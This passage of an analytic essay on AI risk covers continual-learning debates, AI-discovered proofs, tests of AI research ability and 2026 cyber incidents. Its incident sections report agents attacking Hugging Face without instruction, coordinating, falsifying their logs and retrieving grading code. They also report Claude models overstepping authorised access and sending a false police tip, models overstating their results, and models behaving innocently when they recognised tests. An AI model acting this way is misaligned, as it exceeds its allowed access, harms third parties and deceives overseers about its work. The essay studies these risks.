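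This prediction can be tested before anyone builds a superintelligence. Evidence against it would be an AI that does months of original medical research unaided, has real chances to take extra computing power, delay its own shutdown or build a less restrained helper, and takes none of them even when they would help with its work. One such system would be weak evidence, but a series of them, each more capable than the last and at least as restrained, would be strong evidence, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect restraint to get harder as AI gets smarter. Their prediction would gain support if more capable systems overreached more often despite training against it.

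The chances to overreach would also have to look real to the AI. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which models recognised tests and acted innocently to pass them. Records of ordinary use would therefore be more convincing than staged trials, but they would have to be very long. If an AI passes up 10,000 independent chances to overreach, its true rate of overreaching could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would produce about 3,000 failures in ten million similar chances.

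MIRI sometimes makes the stronger claim that no amount of behavioural testing can show that a superintelligence is friendly, because no test gives it a real option to take over. If so, even a long series of restrained systems would be weak evidence that a superintelligence would be safe, and the case for danger would rest almost entirely on the theoretical argument. Thorstad and Tarsney find that argument too weak to settle the matter without knowing more about the AI's goals.

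## Whether language models can do original research and invent their successors

Much of the disagreement about where catastrophic AI will come from is about how much original research language models can do. If they can develop new ideas and keep building on them, they might become superintelligent or design a system that does. If they can only extend what people have already worked out, people will have to find whatever is missing.

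### What the critics think is missing

Steven Byrnes claims that language models can't build up a new field of knowledge without human examples, because they can't keep learning after training the way a person does over a career.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* describes what Byrnes counts as "real" continual learning. The learner gains new ways of understanding the world as well as new facts. It can go from random weights to expert ability, building on what it learned earlier, and can work out things that nobody around it knows. AlphaZero did all of this within chess, but a chatbot that records a user's favourite colour in a database does not. One commenter objected that this definition was arbitrary, since a big enough database could hold the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks. Byrnes thinks, however, that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which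 a 15-year-old grows into a leading expert.

In his thought experiment, Byrnes takes literally a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines sealing a country of human geniuses in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in and no news from outside. Whoever opened it would find new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes asks whether language models could do the same.

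Amodei suggested that longer context windows might be enough for continual learning. Byrnes replies by scaling up his linear algebra thought experiment to a giant textbook for an entirely new science. He thinks a model with frozen weights would "absolutely not" be able to understand, criticise and extend that science, and he adds that a century of research would produce many such books, each relying on the last. He accepts that future language models might match the human geniuses for about a minute.

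Byrnes also argues that imitation can't supply the missing ability. Suppose developers train a transformer to imitate a deep Q network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error, as the network improves over a million rounds of practice. They then freeze the transformer's weights and use it to choose the moves. To keep improving as the network did, the transformer would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, the effect of millions of changes to the network's weights. An ideal predictor that searched every possible program would find the learning algorithm itself. Training a transformer finds only the transformer that best matches the network's play, and Byrnes doubts that the match would be close over a long run.

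This argument applies only to models whose weights stay fixed. Liron Shapira suggested to Byrnes that a process could take notes on an AI's work and start another training run every few days. Byrnes says that a system like this might or might not be possible, but that the learning would then come from the retraining procedure, not from imitation. He also warns readers not to take the essay as proof that language models can't reach superintelligence. So the sealed data centre argument is strong against the idea that longer contexts are enough, but much weaker against scenarios in which companies retrain their models every day.

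Two essays present simple fixes as more promising. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and stored memories can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes, though it concedes that updating a model while people use it usually makes it forget other things. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that lasting changes to the weights may be closer than people assume. Byrnes could accept the first essay's claim, since most people wouldn't count founding a science as a practical purpose.

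*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that language models fall short at abduction, which means inventing a cause to explain a single surprising result. Deduction derives what must follow from a rule, and induction finds a rule that fits many cases. The paper argues that Einstein managed abduction by imagining physical experiences, which let him write down axioms that no existing text contained. If that is right, a model could prove very hard theorems and still be unable to propose a theory like general relativity.

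### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and Li(*x*) is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for some constant *C*

|π(*x*) − Li(*x*)| ≤ *C* √*x* log *x*

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

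Few people expected this so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he decided to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him and made dozens of suggestions that amazed him.

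His main example concerns a method of Sergei Stepanov's for counting the solutions of certain equations in finite number systems. The method uses a polynomial of degree *D* that is zero at each of the *N* solutions, with each zero repeated *m* times. Since a polynomial can have at most *D* zeros, counting repeats,

*N* ≤ *D*/*m*

More repeated zeros therefore give a tighter limit on the number of solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number, so the method did not seem to work for ordinary primes. The new proof imitates repeated zeros with theta lifts, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* theta lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*.

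Another AI result seems to have helped. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced work related to Stepanov's method, and ends 41 days later. OpenAI's AI also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October. This is a weaker statement in which the error grows no faster than *x* raised to some fixed power below 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof.

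When Byrnes used the hypothesis as an example in *Foom & Doom 1*, he imagined a critic saying that billions of dollars would surely have solved it, and answered "Maybe! But not necessarily." AI companies then spent billions, mostly on general-purpose models, and the problem was solved 17 months after he published the essay. His basic point, that a large reward doesn't guarantee quick discovery, still holds, because the hypothesis resisted mathematicians for 167 years. But the example now suggests that AI can speed up such discoveries, and it might find the idea that Byrnes expects to replace language models.

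### Three other results

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure form of the theory is well defined, which solves half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), in "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory", said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. The system may have supplied the final steps of a programme that people had largely designed.

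The result on matrix multiplication is harder to explain as the completion of other people's plans. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*³ operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected that the best possible value was 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (November 2026). For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, this reduces the school method's 10¹⁸ operations to about 3 × 10¹³. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. In November, OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

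The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and researchers had assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. They had assumed the same about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps. "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP" (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened. The practical improvement is tiny. For a billion numbers, lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by less than 2%. But researchers had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard, so the refutation undermines those arguments.

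### How original the methods were

Both results went against what experts expected, so the AI can't have just repeated the literature. A system that could only repeat the most common opinion in its training data would have guessed 2 for the matrix exponent and taken the 3SUM assumption for granted. The AI still worked on questions that people had asked, using concepts that people had developed.

The Riemann proof is harder to judge because no one has read it. Alpöge tried to turn it into ordinary mathematical prose. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the attempt passed 250,000 pages before Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof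 greatly, perhaps very soon.

In March 2026 Tao said that the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that it needed no new type of mathematics as far as anyone can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching further ahead than a person could. Alpöge's account fits Tao's second alternative better. Claude combined known tools, including Stepanov's idea and theta lifts, in a way that surprised a specialist. Brute force may explain how Claude found the details, but finding such a combination, even by search, is part of what mathematicians call insight.

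This is consistent with what Byrnes told Shapira early in 2026. He said a language model with all the necessary background might come up with a concept as important as schemes, a central idea of modern geometry. But he doubted that it could then spend months playing with the concept and building on it if the concept existed only in its context window.

The length of the proof gives some reason to question that doubt. At ten tokens a line, 17 million lines come to about 170 million tokens, almost certainly far more than Claude could read at one time, so it must have relied heavily on earlier results stored in files. Lean makes this much easier than it would be in most fields, because once a computer has checked a result, later steps can use it without anyone having to understand its proof again. Language models in a sealed data centre with a proof checker might therefore make a great deal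 of progress in mathematics, but they would have no such help with philosophy or biology.

### Tests of AI as an AI researcher

Companies say much more about the problems their models solve than about the models' failures, so a list of successes can't show how often the models succeed. A test with a task chosen in advance avoids this bias.

The research group Epoch AI ran one, and described it in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method, and each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Epoch measured how much of the human improvement they achieved:

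share of the gain = (AI method's score − starting score) / (human method's score − starting score)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent methods.

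In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tried a more open-ended test. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published, so the answers could not be in the training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both.

Both tests are small. An agent that produces acceptable work with probability *p* would fail twice in a row with probability (1 − *p*)², which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 78%. Two rejections therefore rule out little beyond agents with success rates that high. The original researchers may also have favoured answers like their own, and Epoch's test covered a single invention, which may have been unusually hard to find.

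The tests are nonetheless the most direct evidence on whether language models can design their successors, because they concern AI research rather than mathematics. Their results support the critics' view of the models tested. The evidence about newer models is weaker, and this problem will recur, because by the time a strong model is available for testing, its training data often already describes the discoveries that would make good tests.

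### Why a cheap check matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by arguing that the methods behind it should work for anything one can definitely test, including how to "make AI better at making AI". Williams instead considers the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

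A simple calculation shows why checking makes such a difference. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand. With 5,000 independent attempts and a perfect checker, the chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If a judge replaces the checker and accepts every good answer but also 1% of the bad ones, 5,000 attempts will yield about 5 good answers and 50 bad ones that the judge accepts, so only about one in eleven accepted answers is good. A 1% error rate would be remarkably low in open-ended research, where experts can disagree for years about whether an idea is any good.

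AI research lies in between. Epoch's task was checkable in one sense, since a training method gets a score, but the models still did badly, probably because each check is slow and expensive. Lean can test a step of a proof in moments, but testing a training method means running it, often for hours on expensive chips, and a method that works in a small run may fail in a large one. A few thousand dollars does not pay for thousands of such tests. The models therefore had to choose a few promising experiments and interpret the results correctly, which takes a kind of judgement they don't need in mathematics when they have a proof checker.

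If this explanation is right, the failure is partly due to a limited budget. A company that spent a thousand times more on experiments might get a good method out of the same model, though by trial and error. The explanation also implies that progress will come first in the parts of AI research where small, cheap tests are reliable, such as making existing code run faster. Finding a new paradigm is probably hardest, because an early version of a better paradigm may score worse than a mature language model, and a researcher who relied on scores would abandon it.

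### Models that lead research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company also reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September" (October 2026). The gap between the two figures suggests that people still decide what most of the code is for.

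The 26% rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Epoch found that models overstated their results when they wrote up their research, which is a reason to be cautious about their ratings of such work too. Even if the figure is accurate, the immediate speed-up could be modest. If Claude's share of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. To speed up research tenfold in this way, AI would have to take over 90% of it. At the rate of change from February to August, that might not take long, but two estimates six months apart don't establish a trend, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

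Genewein and colleagues describe what could happen if better AI speeds up the research that improves it. Under ordinary exponential growth, ability doubles at regular intervals. With this feedback, each doubling can take less time than the last. In the simplest such model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ability becomes infinite on a definite date. Real systems run into limits long before that. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where the limits are for automated AI research, which has only just begun.

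Most of this research could be about improving language models. Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement and paradigm shifts as separate paths to superintelligence that might operate at the same time. If a language model found the next paradigm, recursive improvement would have led to a paradigm shift.

### Could a language model find the next paradigm?

Adam Marblestone, who thinks an AI based on neuroscience might be dangerous, told *Transformer* that scaling doesn't have to solve continual learning automatically, since a scaled-up model might invent the solution "because it's a researcher". He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for language models to go outside the current paradigm. Other people quoted or described in the same article expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

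In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes disagreed with the prediction that language models will invent their successors. He expected them to be helpful in the way that Google and the programming library PyTorch are. He also wasn't sure he cared whether the prediction was right, because he wants to prepare for what happens after the new paradigm arrives, whoever discovers it. He considers the period before then the lesser problem, and one that most safety researchers already work on.

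His first answer poorly describes a model that can propose a chain of theta lifts. It has held up better as a prediction about the next paradigm, and Epoch's results are what he would have expected. But it is in some tension with his other beliefs. He thinks the brain's method has a fairly simple core, that neuroscientists have already published a great many of the relevant details, and that language models might find an important new concept when all the ingredients are available. Those conditions would help a language model discover that core. To resist that conclusion, he would have to say that some ingredients are still missing, or that the core is simple only to someone who already understands it.

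The second answer is reasonable for someone who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, since that problem is the same whoever invents it. It is less useful for predicting when and where the danger will arise. Byrnes expects small groups with toy models to make the breakthrough, within perhaps 5 to 25 years. If language models make the breakthrough instead, the date depends on how fast they improve, and it will more likely happen inside a large company that has many copies of the best models and the chips to run them. Such a company might be easier to watch than thousands of independent researchers, but it could also build a large version of the new system much faster.

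### Descent by design and by authorship

An AI can descend from language models in two ways. It can share their design, as a language model with an added form of memory would, or it can be a different kind of system that language models invented. A system of the second kind need not have anything else in common with today's models.

| | Successor keeps the language-model design | Successor has a new design |
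|---|---|---|
| **People do most of the research** | A company adds continual learning to a chatbot | Researchers discover the brain's learning method |
| **Language models do most of the research** | OpenBrain's "neuralese" system in *AI 2027* | Marblestone's possibility |

Byrnes expects the top right-hand box. People who say that dangerous AI will come from today's line of research usually mean the left-hand column, but some of their arguments, such as how quickly AI is taking over research, support the whole bottom row. Someone could accept those arguments and still agree with Byrnes that the dangerous system won't be a language model.

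Whether a language model invents its successor matters most for when that successor arrives, because progress in language models would bring even a very different system closer. The successor's behavior would depend more on its design. A system that learned from reward alone would not inherit the human-like habits a language model picked up by imitating people merely because the model wrote its code. But if the model also wrote the system's reward function or training material, some of the model's values and mistakes could carry over.

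### Experiments that could decide the matter

The most informative experiment would test whether a model can make a known discovery without having read about it. For instance, researchers could train a model only on text from before the transformer, ask it to find a better method of machine translation within a fixed budget, and score the result with Epoch's measure. A success would not give anyone a dangerous new method, because people already know the answer.

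The practical problems are serious. There is less text from before 2017, so the model would be weaker than current ones for reasons unrelated to originality. Adding later text on other subjects would help, but one overlooked tutorial on the method could give the answer away. The question itself is also a hint, because it implies that a better method exists, though mixing in questions with no known answer would reduce that effect. Researchers would also need to test many discoveries. If a model matched the human method in 10 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 27% to 73%.

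The same model could take a series of increasingly hard tests. First, it would get a textbook on the withheld subject in its context window and answer questions that require real understanding. Then it would try to prove results that the book leaves out. Finally, a fresh copy would try to develop the subject without the book. Byrnes predicts failure at the first stage if the subject is unfamiliar enough, so a clear pass with frozen weights would count heavily against his view. If the model failed with frozen weights but passed after training on its own notes, developers could add the missing ability. A model that absorbed and extended the subject but never found it unaided would fit the diagnosis in *LLMs can’t jump*.

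Someone could also run a small version of the sealed data centre for a few months. One group of models would keep its weights fixed and share notes, and another would retrain regularly on its own work. Each group would have a branch with a proof checker and a branch without one, and outside experts would set new problems every week. If Byrnes is right, the models with fixed weights should stop improving as their notes pile up. Steady improvement in the branches with a checker would be impressive but no longer very surprising after the autumn of 2026. Steady improvement without a checker would be more informative, if the subject required the models to judge for themselves which ideas were worth keeping.

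## Dangerous abilities and incidents in present systems

Language models could do serious harm without inventing a successor if their current abilities are dangerous enough. The strongest evidence so far concerns computer security. The evidence on misuse comes mostly from tests in which people told a model to attack something, while the evidence on loss of control comes from incidents in which models did things nobody had asked them to do.

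### Breaking into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and lets AI models try to break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended network. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models have since beaten its hardest network, Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy with a security company, followed many of the usual defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in.

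| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built some of their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. Its chief executive had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

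The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78%, but the rate could be lower on other networks.

The missing security team may be the most important of these conditions. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack and every test of finding and exploiting flaws. But on evading detection, which Zero Energy did not test, it scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

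OpenAI has nonetheless given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", and the institute considers its results consistent with that rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could endanger real systems but saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, so the rating depends partly on how much protection counts as hardened.

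The low price of the attack matters more to catastrophic risk than a break-in at any one company, because skilled attackers are scarce and many copies of a model can run at once. At the median cost, a thousand attacks like the one on Zero Energy would take $168,000 of model use. Many would presumably fail or set off alarms against real networks, but an attacker who wanted to disrupt hospitals or electricity companies across a country would not need all of them to work.

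Ordinary users don't get the model that the institute tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors suspicious accounts, so a persistent attacker might do better or worse. Someone who stole the model's weights could also remove safeguards of this kind.

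### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A program's maker can usually fix an ordinary flaw with an update, but these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so people must replace the affected methods wherever they use them. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards based on different mathematics in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

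Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public from the encryption flaws their models found. They have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws are. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but on the same day the agency and two other federal bodies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be accurate if exploiting the flaws takes a government's resources, because state secrets would then be at risk long before most bank accounts.

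The companies do not reveal whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found the same ones, a third developer with a similar model could probably find them too, and according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Secrecy would then allow some time for the move to new standards, but how much is unknown.

### Biological weapons

Official assessments of biological risk are less definite. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution, because it had not determined whether the model had reached the level of ability that requires them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would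 help novices make such weapons.

In August 2026, OpenAI similarly could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability. By November it had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating. Biological ability is harder to settle, because no one can ethically run the equivalent of Zero Energy. The institute can let a model wreck a simulated network, but it can't ask volunteers to try making a pathogen that could start a pandemic. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or practical tasks with harmless organisms. Even if a model answers the questions perfectly, a novice using it might still lack the materials, equipment or manual skill to do the work.

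"We cannot rule it out" could therefore describe a model that would be nearly useless to a terrorist or one without which an attack would fail. The statement justifies precautions but is much weaker evidence of a dangerous ability than evidence that a model has broken into a network twelve times. Some of the biological and chemical risk would remain even if language models stopped improving, because specialised programs like the drug-design software in the 2022 experiment can also contribute to it.

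### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended each one to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them later joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers.

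The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Some put their own task at risk by running experiments to get information for the group. They also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found falsified passages, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Much of this effort was unnecessary. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

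METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, which conflicts with Yann LeCun's explanation that the agents did exactly what their developers had asked. The behaviour fits better with Steven Byrnes's concern that reinforcement learning favours whatever gets a high score, though we can't tell from the incident alone which part of the training was responsible. LeCun was right that the containment was poor. According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026), on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

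METR's numbers are approximate because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. But the investigators had the agents' messages and over a thousand unredacted transcripts, so there is little doubt about the main events.

### Incidents with Claude

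Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

The false instructions explain only part of the behaviour. When researchers edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic also says that, unlike the Hugging Face attack, each case involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise and never tried to hide what it had done.

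The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, though only about 2% of them contained enough signs of internet access for a closer look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test by the AI Security Institute in which internet access was deliberately on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs, or about a fifth. Such behaviour can therefore be rare across all uses but common in the few situations where a model has both the means and a reason to overstep.

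The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are milder, but some come from the company's everyday work. For example, Claude got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. In one case, described in Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip" (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal.

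A year earlier, Anthropic had argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Such an argument has to rely on the models' good behaviour, their limited ability or people's precautions. The incidents of 2026 give less reason to trust the behaviour of the companies' newer systems or the precautions around them, and Zero Energy weakens the case for relying on the systems' limited ability.

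### Models that companies have not released

The companies have not released their most capable systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources, who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises their accounts. They described models far more capable than anything on sale, which were hard and in some cases impossible to contain or control even during internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the company, offer narrower products or stop training stronger ones.

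These people are well placed to know, but their accounts are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a journalist. "Impossible to control" could also mean two very different things, that a model keeps ignoring an instruction or that it can escape from the company's computers. Keeping a model internal would prevent most misuse by outsiders but would do much less to prevent loss of control, since the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

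### Severe harm and permanent loss of control

Together, the tests and incidents are good evidence that the current line of research can lead to serious harm. They are much weaker evidence that its systems could permanently take power from humanity, which would require several further abilities.

| What lasting control would require | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Acting against the developers' wishes | Agents attacked Hugging Face knowing that it was outside their task |
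| Cooperating in large numbers | About 1,200 agents shared information and divided up work |
| Hiding what they do | Small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated |
| Defeating defenders who fight back | None from Zero Energy, which had no active defenders |
| Surviving a determined attempt to shut them down | None from these incidents; the Hugging Face attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended |
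| Keeping power stations and chip factories running without people | None from these incidents |

Byrnes thinks language models will never meet the last requirement, running the world alone. That would mean solving new problems for decades without human help, and he doubts that the models can keep learning in the way this would take.

But an AI could cause a catastrophe even if it couldn't manage without people. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word for any event with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. A long blackout or an engineered pandemic could have such consequences even if every AI system stopped working soon afterwards. Byrnes only leans towards thinking that language models could not kill everyone in such a way. An AI that still needed people might also gain lasting control, since it could pay or threaten them to keep the machines running.

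According to the argument from convergent goals, a far-sighted AI has some reason to protect whoever maintains its hardware, at least until it can replace them. That reason does little to protect people from a group like Aum Shinrikyo, or from AI agents that aim only for a high score on a test that ends in a few days.

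## How far safety work and regulation would carry over to a different kind of AI

Companies and governments have designed most of their precautions with language models in mind. If the dangerous system turns out to be a different kind of AI, only some of those precautions will still work, depending on how much they rely on features unique to language models.

### Whether today's models are evidence about AGI

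In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that people use "AI" both for the systems that current training produces and for hypothetical agents that model the world as well as humans do, plan around obstacles and can plot in secret. The classic arguments for catastrophe are about these agents, and he saw little reason to assume that findings about language models would apply to them.

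Ruthenis accepted the evidence that the language models of 2023 weren't secretly plotting. He took it as a sign that language models would not become AGI, rather than as a sign that AGI would be safe, as optimists did. He thought the same limit kept them from taking over the world and from founding new sciences, so engineers who removed it to make a system more capable would also make it dangerous. They might not notice the danger, because an engineer convinced that language models are safe could make one small change to the architecture and still think of the result as a language model.

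In the comments, he conceded that his title might be inaccurate and that current systems provide some data on how training shapes a network. He still held that today's models may lack central parts of an AGI's thinking, so an AGI may not share their limits. The commenter who had pressed him agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about more powerful systems, but expected to learn a good deal from careful experiments, such as deliberately building and studying a misaligned model.

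Another reply is that deep learning engineers can usually try a method on a small network and then on a series of larger ones, and that what works at one size tends to work at the next. If so, safety methods for today's models should carry over to bigger models of the same kind, unless alignment needs fundamentally different techniques at each size. Ruthenis could accept this, because he is worried about a change to a different kind of AI.

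Events since 2023 have weakened his premise. He wrote that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without turning them into agents, as long as the training setup stayed the same. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without being told to, and they falsified some of their records. He could answer that reinforcement learning had changed the setup. But by his own reasoning, models that behave more like the agents he fears also provide more data about those agents.

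Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider the current approach a dead end for alignment, but they think researchers can still learn a lot from today's models. On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that these models show enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades. For example, nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, and finding out might teach researchers about intelligence in general. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably expect such understanding to carry over to a different kind of AI better than today's safety methods would.

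### Tests, interpretability and feedback

Tests of ability depend least on a system's design. The AI Security Institute could test any system that can operate a computer on its simulated network, Zero Energy, and count the break-ins without knowing how the system works. But evaluators need time, and they need the system to stay the same while they test it. A system that learns continually would change during testing. If Steven Byrnes is right that a single training run might take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week, evaluators may also have no time to test it.

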